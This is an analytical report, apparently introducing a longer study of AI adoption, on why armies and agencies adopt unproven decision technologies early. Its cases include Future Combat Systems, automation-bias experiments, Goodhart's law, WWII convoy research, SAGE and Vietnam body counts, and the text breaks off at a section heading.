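# Why institutions adopt immature decision technologies early, and what that predicts for AI

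## What immature decision technologies are, and why their early adoption needs explaining

Armies, police forces and public agencies often adopt analytic tools before anyone has shown that the tools improve their decisions. In May 2003, for example, the US Army began developing Future Combat Systems, a set of 14 vehicles, sensors and weapons that would share one information network and let a brigade see the enemy first and act first. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 52 critical technologies at the program's start. None had yet worked as a near-final prototype in realistic conditions, and 42 had not got beyond the laboratory. GAO had warned in 2003, in *FCS Program Issues*, that many of the critical technologies were "significantly immature". The Army went ahead, and the Pentagon later cancelled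 the program.

### Terms

A decision technology is a metric, model, computer system or doctrine that an organization uses to judge what is happening or decide what to do. Examples include a weekly count of enemy dead and a program that ranks neighborhoods by expected burglaries. A decision technology is immature until someone has shown, under realistic conditions, that it improves the decisions it is meant to support. Early adoption means putting it into working use while it is still immature. By this definition, the Army had not yet adopted Future Combat Systems in 2003, because no brigade was using the network, but it had committed itself to the system, and a commitment of that size raises the same question.

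A decision technology is immature when there is little evidence of how well it works. It may still turn out to be excellent, and an organization that adopted it early will then look farsighted.

A tool can fall short in three ways, which require different evidence. One is that it may not work. When GAO reported in 2009, the Army had tested its new network with only 30 radios. A brigade might need 5,000, and networks of this type perform worse as radios are added.

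A tool may also work correctly without improving decisions. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A tool may improve decisions only in narrow conditions. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, gives an example in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026). Precision weapons, long-range sensors and networked command helped US forces defeat Iraq's regular army quickly in 2003 but were of limited use against the insurgency that followed.

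Engineers can test on a bench whether a device works, but learning whether it improves decisions requires comparing similar people facing similar choices, some with the device and some without. A good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

### Automation bias

The Vincennes crew rejected a correct output, an error psychologists call algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the opposite error, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It can take the form of an error of omission, in which an operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or an error of commission, in which the operator acts on wrong advice.

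Kahn and colleagues measured errors of commission among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A comparison group of 702 members of the public, of similar age and education, had done the same task in 2022. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%.

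Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust AI more often than they trust it too much. That figure looks too high. It covers nearly every easier round in which an AI gave advice, so it seems to count people as rejecting advice when they kept a first answer that already agreed with the AI.

Estimates of automation bias vary with the people, the task and the effort needed to correct an error. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers who had no stake in the answer, and the evidence was much weaker among experts working in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists did better overall with AI help, and the bias appeared at a rate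 of about 7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected its errors less often when a correction took extra work.

Making automation more accurate does not eliminate these errors. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people commit more of them with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A tool's accuracy therefore cannot be used as a measure of how accurate people's decisions are when they use it.

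### Readiness levels, demonstrations and operational tests

Engineers have a standard scale, technology readiness levels (TRLs), for the narrower question of whether a device works. NASA devised it, and the US Department of Defense adopted it to judge whether a technology was ready to go into a weapon. Each step up the scale requires the technology to work in a more complete form or in more realistic conditions.

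| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported a basic principle |
| 2 | Worked out a possible use, still on paper |
| 3 | Shown in a laboratory that separate critical parts can work |
| 4 | Joined rough versions of the components in a laboratory |
| 5 | Joined realistic components and run them in a simulated environment |
| 6 | Run a representative prototype in a relevant environment, such as a high-fidelity laboratory |
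| 7 | Run a near-final prototype in an operational environment, such as an aircraft or vehicle |
| 8 | Finished the system and shown that it works under expected conditions |
| 9 | Operated the finished system successfully under mission conditions |

GAO recommends level 7 before an organization starts developing a product. The Army's engineers argued that anything beyond level 6 was mostly a matter of integration. GAO answered that leading companies consider it part of developing the technology to fit a device within its real limits on space, weight and power.

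The evidence that the levels predict cost overruns and delays is suggestive but thin. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) compares four products. The Comanche helicopter started with key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101%. An anti-armor munition started at levels 2 and 3, and its cost grew by 88%. A satellite at level 6 and a car at level 8 had no cost overruns or delays. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and GAO notes that changes in scope and funding also raised Comanche's cost.

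GAO cautions that an assessment on this scale does not show whether a program will meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance, that a rating may stay current for only one to six months, and that organizations mean different things by a "relevant environment". For decision technologies, the scale has a larger gap because it does not measure whether they improve decisions. A forecasting program that runs every night without a fault can be rated level 9 even if nobody decides better because of it.

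A high rating also depends on who ran the trial. In a demonstration, the developer shows what a system can do, usually with its own staff and in conditions it chooses. In an operational test, typical users try the system under realistic conditions. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the law that governs the armed forces, defines this as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users in combat.

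To protect the test from the people with the most to gain, the U.S. Code also bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct it, except in jobs they would also do when the system is used in combat. Computer modeling or simulation alone does not count as an operational test. A major weapon program cannot go into full production until the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported the results to Congress.

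These rules address an old complaint. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, test agencies in the late 1960s were often subordinate to the organizations that developed the equipment, and the test results almost never went directly to decision makers.

Even so, the rules leave room for early adoption. If the Department puts a system into operational use before deciding on full production, the U.S. Code requires only that the Director report as soon as practicable. A 2017 provision allows, but does not require, the services to report how a new item performs against the one it replaces when they already have the data. The rules also cover only major defense programs, so they do not apply to a body count, a doctrine or a city's crime-forecasting software.

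### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

Many decision technologies supply proxy measures, which are countable quantities that stand in for goals that are hard to measure. Arrests may stand in for public safety, for example, and test scores for learning. Large organizations cannot do without proxies, and many proxies work well until someone attaches a reward to them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a pattern in the data is likely to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

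An example with invented figures illustrates the mechanism. A city has 10 health inspectors who each work 40 hours a week. A thorough restaurant inspection takes four hours and finds a serious hazard one time in five, so the department completes 100 inspections a week and finds 20 hazards. At this stage the number of inspections is a fair guide to the goal, since inspectors who complete more of them find more hazards. Then the director starts promoting inspectors based on how many inspections they complete, and a one-hour quick visit also counts as an inspection. The table shows the weekly results as inspectors shift their hours to quick visits, under two assumptions about how often a quick visit finds a hazard.

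| Hours spent on quick visits | Inspections | Hazards found, if quick visits find one in 20 | Hazards found, if quick visits find one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 250 | 20 | 14 |
| All | 400 | 20 | 8 |

The count quadruples in either case. If quick visits find a hazard one time in 20, the city catches no more hazards than before. If they find one in 50, it catches 60% fewer while reporting its best performance yet. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of the law. Chasing the measure is useless in the weak form and harmful in the strong one. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. Where very large gaps are not too rare, pushing the measure up tends to select the cases in which it is most misleading. Their proof assumed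 that the gap was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the kind of effect stays the same when extreme values of both the gap and the goal are rare.

The inspectors raised the count in a way that did not advance the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who call this the causal version of the law. In the adversarial version, people who know the measure manipulate it, for instance by logging visits they never made. In the extremal version, a relationship between the measure and the goal that held in the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. The regressional version needs no misconduct. When a proxy matches the goal imperfectly, the highest-scoring cases owe part of their score to the mismatch,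 so they do less well on the goal than their scores suggest.

The law applies to the adoption of tools as well as to their contents. An agency that rewards managers for using a new system will soon have high usage figures but will know little about whether the system helps.

### Why early adoption is a puzzle

Some large organizations start using unproven tools quickly, even though large organizations have a reputation for changing slowly. Routines, budget cycles, training and the number of people who can refuse a change all protect the existing way of working, so one would expect unproven tools to meet the most resistance.

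Optimism may partly explain early adoption. Lin recalls that in 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defense. The United States opened a single operational missile defense site in 1975 and shut it within months because of its cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. Lin attributes such forecasts partly to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take and what it will cost, and partly to the US military's "can-do" culture. He added on a podcast, Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), that people can describe a technology nobody has yet in a way that "glosses over difficulties".

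But optimism can't explain why organizations adopt some immature tools early and turn down others, because nearly every new tool comes with hopeful forecasts. Need explains some of the difference. A commander whose present methods are failing may reasonably try something unproven, because waiting is risky too. Six incentives may explain more, and this report considers them as hypotheses throughout the cases.

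- Rivalry: an organization adopts for fear that a competitor will do so first. The competitor may be a foreign army or another service at home.
- Resources: it adopts to win a budget, or to cover more tasks than its present means allow. GAO notes that program managers may accept immature technology because its promised performance is vital to getting funds.
- Legitimacy: it adopts because outsiders expect a modern organization to have the technology. Owning the tool may then be enough, whatever the staff do with it.
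- Careers: individuals win promotion for adopting a tool or for reporting that it works. They may well have moved to another post before the results come in.
- Vendors: a seller who gains from early customers applies pressure or offers inducements. Contractors, by GAO's account, may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before a contract award.
- Cost-shifting: people outside the organization bear the cost of its errors. This is a condition more than a motive, and it takes away a reason to wait.

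Several of these causes can operate at once, which makes them hard to tell apart, but they don't all lead to the same predictions. If rivalry is the main cause, a welfare office with no competitor should adopt immature tools less eagerly than an army. If it matters that other people bear the harm from mistakes, organizations should take more care over tools whose mistakes harm their own members.

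Failures alone cannot show why institutions adopt immature decision technologies early. They supply most of the histories because they produce audits, lawsuits and inquiries, while a tool that worked soon stops looking risky. Even if rivalry were present in nine out of ten failures, that would mean little until someone counted how often it was present in successes. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also led the United States to develop precision weapons, sensors and networked command in the 1970s and 1980s. Lin recounts how these helped a US-led coalition drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, in a ground campaign of 100 hours. The count should also include organizations that considered the same tools and decided to wait, but these are the hardest to find because a decision not to buy rarely leaves much of a record.

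## Wartime operational research and the SAGE air-defense computer, 1940–1963

The earliest case, British operational research, was a success. During the Second World War, British commanders brought scientists into their headquarters to analyze combat records and recommend changes in tactics. The best-known practitioner of operational research was the physicist Patrick Blackett. His team at Coastal Command, the air force's maritime branch, included two future Nobel laureates, according to *Coastal Command's Operational Research Section (CC-ORS)* (2019). He later became the navy's director of operational research.

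### Why larger convoys lost fewer ships

In the autumn of 1942 German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking merchant ships in the North Atlantic at a crippling rate. Most of these ships already crossed in convoys, groups that sailed together with warships as escorts. Blackett's group knew that more escorts reduced losses, and that about eight hours of air cover a day cut them by a third. But the navy could not count on getting more aircraft soon. *May 1943* (MSW, 2020) recounts that the analysts looked for a change that would work quickly and turned to how the navy organized its convoys.

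The arguments for small convoys were that they could travel faster, because a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship, and that they might be harder for U-boats to find. The navy's escort rule did not fit this view. It gave each convoy three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships, on the assumption that this made convoys of every size equally safe. Weapons and Warfare describes Blackett's example of three 20-ship convoys with five escorts each. If they sailed together, the 60 ships would have 15 escorts, but the rule required only nine.

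According to a Naval Submarine League review of a book by Stephen Budiansky, Blackett found the advantage of larger convoys in the loss statistics, and another analyst then supplied the geometrical explanation. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy, while escorts guard its edge. If the spacing between ships stays the same, doubling the number of ships doubles the area, but the perimeter grows only with the square root of the area, by a factor of about 1.4. If two convoys of 30 ships, with six escorts each, merge into one, the 12 escorts have 1.4 times the old perimeter to guard, so there are about 40% more escorts per mile.

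A denser escort screen would have been little help if a big convoy had drawn many more U-boats or had let each one sink many more ships. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a product of the US Navy's wartime research, estimates that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships. Doubling the size of every convoy would therefore make each one detectable from about 26% farther away but halve the number at sea, so U-boats would make about 37% fewer contacts. According to the same study, a U-boat that got into firing position did not sink many more ships in a big convoy, because a torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could cross only three or four columns of ships, however many the convoy had.

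The analysts compared these estimates with records of attacks in 1941 and 1942 by wolf packs, groups of U-boats that gathered around one convoy. The last column of the table shows the ships sunk per attack divided by the average convoy size in each size group. The printed average for convoys of 45 to 54 ships is 78.3, which is impossible, so the table uses the middle of that range.

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Ships sunk per U-boat | Ships sunk per attack | Share of convoy sunk |
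|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 64% |
| 15–24 | 8 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 0.9 | 4.9 | about 10% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 14% |

In the four middle groups, which include 39 of the 42 attacks, a pack sank about five or six ships whatever the convoy's size, so larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. The smallest and largest groups contain too few attacks to prove much. These shares are far higher than the average share lost per crossing, because packs attacked only a minority of convoys.

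Convoy size only partly explains the Allied victory. *Numbers are Essential* credits the sudden defeat of the wolf packs in the spring of 1943 to additional escorts, long-range aircraft and escort carriers. The advantage of large convoys also depended on German tactics. Royal Navy analysts worried that U-boats might start firing salvos from a distance into the whole mass of ships, which would have worked best against large, dense convoys.

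### Why the method worked

Between August 1942 and January 1943, 94 convoys sailed in the four main North Atlantic series, or about one every two days. U-boats sank 117 of the 3,647 ships in these convoys. Results came often enough that analysts could learn within weeks that they were wrong. The count of losses was also hard to manipulate, because a ship that failed to reach port was missing whatever anyone wrote in a report. It therefore tracked the goal of getting ships to port much more closely than most proxies track theirs.

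US analysts studied whether faster convoys lost fewer ships. Among eastbound convoys, the slow ones lost 4.6% of their ships and the fast ones 1.3%. Among westbound convoys the gap almost disappeared, at 3.7% and 3.2%. The analysts reconstructed the routes and found that westbound convoys had sailed 200 to 400 miles farther south, where they had less air cover from Iceland. Aircraft had made 40 attacks on U-boats around the eastbound convoys and only five around the westbound ones. The analysts then compared only convoys that had taken northerly routes, and found that slow convoys lost 1.9 ships each and fast ones 1.3. This compared similar convoys facing similar dangers, although speeds had not been assigned at random.

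The advice was also easy to act on, because the navy could change the size of the next convoy and change it back if losses rose. Large convoys had no commercial vendor and required no new budget. The strongest pressure to act came from the failure of existing methods. One of the six incentives may still have been present, because civilian crews bore much of the risk of a mistake. Blackett tested his conclusion by considering how he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic.

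### From combat records to future wars

Operational research spread through the armed forces during the war, and its reputation outlasted the conditions that had made it reliable. One of its main successors in the United States was RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. RAND's analysts developed systems analysis, which compares the costs and effects of weapons and whole forces that a country might buy. Robert McNamara brought the method into the Pentagon's budgeting as Secretary of Defense in the 1960s. Wartime researchers such as Patrick Blackett had studied battles that had already happened, but systems analysts mostly studied nuclear wars that nobody had fought, with no combat results to show when an assumption was wrong.

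RAND also links operational research directly to computerized command. According to MITRE, RAND's System Development Division began helping the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) program a computer network for air defense in April 1955. The division became a separate company in November 1956, with a $20 million contract to continue the work.

### How SAGE turned a track into an order

Before the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) network, air controllers worked with slide rules and paper charts and marked the paths of aircraft in grease pencil on Plexiglas boards. The *SAGE Talk Transcript*, a briefing from the period, describes the worry that in a mass raid, fast bombers could arrive before anyone had worked out their tracks. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* and an article on Pocket describe most of the steps by which SAGE was supposed to solve this problem.

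1. Radar stations sent their data to a direction center, a four-story blockhouse that contained an IBM computer.
2. The computer combined the data into one picture and displayed aircraft as blips on the operators' screens. It could track 400 at once.
3. An operator pointed a light gun at a new blip and squeezed the trigger, which marked the blip P for "pending". Staff then checked its track against the flight plans on file.
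4. If the aircraft had strayed from its plan by more than weather or pilot error would explain, controllers tried to reach it by radio. If they failed, an interceptor took off within minutes to look at it.
5. Ground controllers sent the interceptor new data, and it adjusted its course. When the target came within range of the fighter's own radar, the pilot took over, chose a weapon and fired.

People still decided whether to shoot, but they relied on a picture the computer had put together and had only minutes to question it.

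The finished network had 24 direction centers, three combat centers above them and hundreds of radars. The first direction center opened in New Jersey in June 1958, and the Air Force completed the network in 1963. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* reports that the project cost more and took more people than the Manhattan Project.

### Who wanted SAGE

Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up to design SAGE, traces the system to September 3, 1949, when an American weather plane landed in Alaska with radioactive debris that only an atomic explosion could explain. The Soviet Union had the bomb years earlier than American military experts had expected. According to the Office of Air Force History, this and the Korean War created public pressure for a shield against bombers flying over the North Pole. Rivalry and need are hard to separate here, because the danger was real and the existing defense could not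 cope with fast or low-flying aircraft.

They do not explain why the Air Force chose this system. The Air Force was also considering a British alternative, the Comprehensive Display System, which used electronics to give human controllers more information. In 1951 Project Charles, a study group at MIT, advised against it. According to Air Defense Command's *The Birth of SAGE*, the group reasoned that most of the British techniques were six or seven years old and that a central organization such as Lincoln Laboratory should manage all such work. The advice may have been sound, but MIT ran the laboratory the group recommended.

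MIT also needed a use for Whirlwind, an experimental computer its engineers had already built, and their group joined the new laboratory. George Valley, the MIT physicist who had led the Air Force's first committee on the problem in 1950, did not believe that merit alone had won the argument. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a history of how MIT persuaded the commanders, opens with his remark that anyone who thought so was "a potential customer for the Brooklyn Bridge".

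IBM gained a large customer, since the final design included two of its computers at each of the 24 centers. The Air Force, a separate service only since 1947, gained a national mission and the money to carry it out. The Air Force may plausibly have been motivated by a larger budget, but this is harder to document than MIT's campaign.

The Air Force Council backed SAGE after little testing. A trial network on Cape Cod, with real radars connected to Whirlwind, began its first tests in September 1953, using only simulated data. On October 28, according to Military Wiki, the Council recommended funding the conversion of the country's air defenses to Lincoln's system. The technology would then have been at about level 5 or 6 on the readiness scale, which did not yet exist. Later trials used real B-47 bombers and interceptors, and the engineers ran a full prototype between 1955 and 1957, but SAGE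 went into operation before anyone had tested it in an exercise covering the continent.

### What the Sky Shield exercises found

That exercise, Operation Sky Shield, came in September 1960, more than two years after the first center opened. American bombers simulated a Soviet attack on North America, and authorities grounded civilian flights to make room for them. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters, ran the defense. It repeated the exercise in October 1961, when eight British Vulcan bombers joined the attackers, and again in September 1962.

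The defenders did badly. According to Smithsonian magazine's account of the declassified findings, nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the aircraft that were detected, 40% then evaded the tracking radars by changing formation or altitude. If that rate held for low flyers, the defenders were tracking only about 30% of them before any fighter tried to intercept. SAGE tracked less than a third of the miles flown within radar coverage. NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming, but the worst trouble came from chaff, strips of metal-coated filament that bombers drop to confuse radar. Chaff forced operators back to manual tracking, and by the time they could see the attackers clearly, the bombers were well past their release points.

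Sources disagree about how many bombers the defenders would have stopped. Smithsonian magazine says no more than a quarter across the Sky Shield exercises, and 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961* gives about 25% for the second. Lance Blyth, NORAD's command historian, wrote for the American Historical Association (2014) that the success rate in the first two never passed 50%. By his figures, the defenders in the third exercise, in 1962, attempted 1,118 engagements against 906 attackers and scored 675 simulated kills, or 60% of attempts. The estimates may differ partly because a rate per engagement leaves out bombers that the defenders never found. The one-quarter figure is probably more accurate for 1961 than for 1962. NORAD was disappointed even with the third result, since a single bomber could destroy a city.

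The exercises were an imperfect measure of SAGE because the Air Force was still installing it, and the figures cover radars, fighters and missiles as well as computers. General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD during the second exercise, argued that flight-safety rules had distorted many results. But the same rules helped the defenders in some respects. NORAD acknowledged that a real enemy would have flown lower, where NORAD's radar was weakest, and nobody simulated the damage nuclear explosions would have done to the defenses.

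Kuter refused to give a score, and the Defense Department would not acknowledge that it had measured the results in detail. NORAD gave its report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and filed it in a secure archive. The Department later ruled that NORAD could deny requests under the Freedom of Information Act because it was a command of two nations. The public saw most of the findings only in 1997, 35 years after the last exercise.

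Some secrecy was justified, because Soviet planners could have learned from the report which tactics worked. The US bomber force learned this from the exercises and made better decisions about how to attack. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson 2025) describes how Strategic Air Command responded by sending bombers in singly at low altitude and canceling designs for new high-altitude ones. Secrecy also kept voters, who were paying for the air-defense system, from comparing the system's performance with its cost.

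### Missiles and the end of the bomber threat

The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, ten months before the first SAGE center opened. SAGE steered fighters and anti-aircraft missiles toward bombers that took hours to cross the Arctic. A ballistic missile makes the trip in about half an hour, most of it above the atmosphere, where those weapons could not reach it. Ballistic missiles could also have destroyed the direction centers and radars before any bombers arrived.

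In its annual report for the year to June 1960, the Department of Defense (1961) described an imminent shift away from a threat of aircraft alone. By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, missiles had become the main threat, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Blyth adds that the United States and Canada thought a much better defense against bombers was too expensive. American strategy came to rely on the threat of retaliation, which required warning of a missile attack more than the ability to shoot down planes.

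The Air Force nevertheless ran SAGE into the 1980s. There was a case for doing so, since the Soviet Union still had bombers and might have been more tempted to use them against undefended airspace. The Air Force had also already paid for the buildings and computers, so keeping SAGE running cost much less than building it had.

### Did SAGE pay off in computing?

Defenders of the project can point to its contributions to computing. Jay Forrester's magnetic-core memory, which MIT's engineers put into Whirlwind to make it reliable, was one of the machine's most important advances. Programmers wrote close to half a million lines of code for SAGE at a time when few people had written a large program. Living Internet's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)* adds that Lawrence Roberts, who later helped create the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, came from Lincoln Laboratory.

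Not all of these benefits depended on fielding the system. The engineers wired the first core memory into Whirlwind on August 8, 1953, before the Air Force Council had recommended the conversion and almost five years before the first direction center opened. A research program that stopped at the prototype would have produced it too. The connection to ARPANET is weaker still, because it runs through a laboratory that went on to do much other work. The case that fielding mattered is strongest for the programmers and IBM, who gained experience by building the same enormous system many times. A smaller program might have taught them less, but a civilian project of similar size, such as one for air traffic control, might have taught them as much.

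## Body counts and computer-scored hamlets in Vietnam, 1965–1973

In most wars a headquarters can follow its progress on a map as the front line moves, but South Vietnam had no front line. The communist insurgents, whom Americans called the Viet Cong, lived among the villagers, and the regular North Vietnamese troops who fought beside them could break off a battle and return months later. Soldiers who held a village by day might not control it at night.

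American officials relied on statistics. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had used statistical analysis to help manage Army Air Forces operations in the Second World War, and he wanted a lot of data on Vietnam. His influence is easy to exaggerate, though, because military briefings remained heavily statistical long after he left office, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history.

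The Americans and their South Vietnamese allies could count their own efforts most easily. According to a HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis, the Army tracked operations conducted, shells fired and ambushes set, even where these were poor measures of progress. A South Vietnamese naval officer recalled that in 1964 American advisers began judging coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the enemy.

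### Attrition and the crossover point

A count of enemy dead seemed more useful because it fit directly into American strategy. The United States never allowed its army to launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so commanders could not win by taking the enemy's territory. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, placed much of its hope in attrition. General William Westmoreland, who led MACV from 1964 to 1968, aimed to reach a "crossover point" at which the communists lost soldiers faster than they could replace them, so that their strength would shrink until they gave up.

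This strategy needs good estimates of both losses and replacements, and small errors matter a great deal near the crossover point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a headquarters believes the enemy loses 8,000 soldiers a month and replaces 7,000, and so is shrinking by 1,000 a month. If the figure for losses is 20% too high, the enemy is really losing about 6,700 and growing by about 300 a month.

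The strategy also required an estimate of how much loss the enemy would accept. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that this estimate was the worst mistake in MACV's reasoning. The US military vastly underestimated the casualties North Vietnam was prepared to take and how far the communists could control their losses by choosing when to fight. A month with little fighting could mean that the enemy was beaten or that he was waiting.

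### Who gained from a high count

The commander of the unit that had done the fighting reported a body count to the headquarters above him, and MACV based its estimate of total enemy losses mainly on these reports. MACV assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 soldiers had died of their wounds or become permanently disabled, and it added them to the total. By 1967 it was adding 35.

Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, said that superiors would radio after a battle to ask for the body count. If he did not know it, they told him to make one up, and eventually he might say 250 to get rid of them. With MACV's later adjustment, that figure would have added about 338 soldiers to the estimate of enemy losses.

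Pressure for good figures also came from the top. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara favored to argue that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it did not happen again. By December he had accepted the bureau's conclusion and stopped pressing for good news, but General Paul Harkins, MACV's commander, kept up the pressure until he left in June 1964.

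During the later escalation, an officer who reported low body counts damaged his chances of promotion. Army officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months. Rebuilding a district or winning support for its government takes much longer, so the benefit would probably have appeared under a successor. A commander could raise the body count within his own tour by seeking out the enemy. Askonas notes that superiors judged officers by the counts those officers supplied, and calls this a case of Goodhart's law. He argues that the figures would have remained a valuable measure if MACV had been able to collect them in secret.

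Some officers responded by inventing bodies, counting the same bodies twice or recording civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy soldiers. Others sent troops on unnecessary missions. The most notorious case was Operation Speedy Express, in which Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and only 748 captured weapons, or about 15 bodies for each weapon. Survivors may have carried some weapons away, and not every insurgent had one, but the gap is hard to explain unless many of the dead were civilians. Officials working to win over the population were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but Ewell received a promotion and a higher command.

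*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) cites a 1970 report by the Army's general counsel that found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the emphasis on body counts encouraged troops to break the rules protecting civilians. This is a severe case of an institution shifting harm onto outsiders, since Vietnamese villagers suffered most from a measure that helped American officers' careers.

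### A model of how a bad metric misleads

Washington's relationship with its forces in Vietnam was what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which a principal depends on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, adapted the standard model to war, with the president and his senior advisers as the principal and the military in the field as the agent. They assume that soldiers always work at full effort, so leaders have to worry only about where that effort goes.

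The value of a campaign, *v*(*a*, *ω*), depends on the agent's action *a* and on the state of the world *ω*, such as the enemy's strength. Leaders cannot observe any of these, only a metric, *p*(*a*, *ω*). An aligned agent chooses the action with the highest value regardless of the metric, while a misaligned agent chooses the action with the highest metric. Because the agent would work hard anyway, a small reward such as a medal or a good assignment is enough to steer it.

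In Blanken and Lepore's example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the agent can attack directly or indirectly. A direct attack is right against a weak enemy, and an indirect one against a strong enemy. Leaders will end the war only when they are sure the value is at least 10. The table shows the value of each combination and its score on three possible metrics.

| Action and enemy | Value to leaders | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
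|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack, weak enemy | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Indirect attack, weak enemy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct attack, strong enemy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect attack, strong enemy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under metric 1, a misaligned agent always chooses the right action, because the right action scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. But leaders then see a 1 in every case and cannot tell a campaign worth 20 from one worth 5, so they keep fighting after they have won.

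Under metric 2, the agent attacks a weak enemy indirectly and a strong enemy directly, which is the worse choice each time. A weak enemy produces a score of 1 and a strong enemy a score of 2, so leaders who understand the agent's motives can work out exactly what is happening, even though the metric is causing them to lose the war.

Metric 3 is a compromise. Against a weak enemy, the agent attacks directly and scores 2, and leaders know they have won. Against a strong enemy, both actions score 1, so the agent may choose either.

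The same table shows how a metric can create false optimism. Suppose leaders use metric 2 and wrongly believe that their forces are aligned. They will take a score of 1 to mean that the forces are attacking a strong enemy indirectly, as they should, and that the campaign is worth 5. In fact the forces are attacking a weak enemy indirectly, and the campaign is worth nothing. Blanken and Lepore show that when an agent is misaligned and leaders are not certain of it, the leaders generally believe they are closer to their goal than they are.

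Blanken and Lepore contrast Vietnam with the Second World War, using an argument the management scholar Steven Kerr made in 1975. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, but those in Vietnam went home after a one-year tour. Leaders in the earlier war could therefore choose metrics purely for the information they gave. That fits the convoy analysts, who could trust the navy to want its ships to arrive.

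The model simplifies the war by sorting agents into two types, although the same officer could want both victory and promotion. It also treats the metric as an accurate record of actions and conditions, so a misaligned agent can raise the score only by acting differently. It therefore explains unnecessary missions better than it explains an invented count of 250.

### What the generals said in 1974

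Douglas Kinnard, MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967, retired from the Army as a brigadier general and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-question survey to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. According to Frank Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, 64% of them (about 111) completed it. Kinnard published the results in *The War Managers* in 1977.

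Of those who replied, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy and friendly dead, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general wrote, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" from command.

More than a third of the 173 generals surveyed did not reply, and they may have held different views. Even if all of them had trusted the body counts, about four in ten of the 173 would still have called the counts often inflated. The generals replied after American troops had left and the war had lost public support, which may have made some of them more critical than they were at the time. But they had also run the system and had reason to defend it. The survey cannot show how large the exaggeration was, since counts could have been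 inflated often but only slightly.

### Were the totals wrong?

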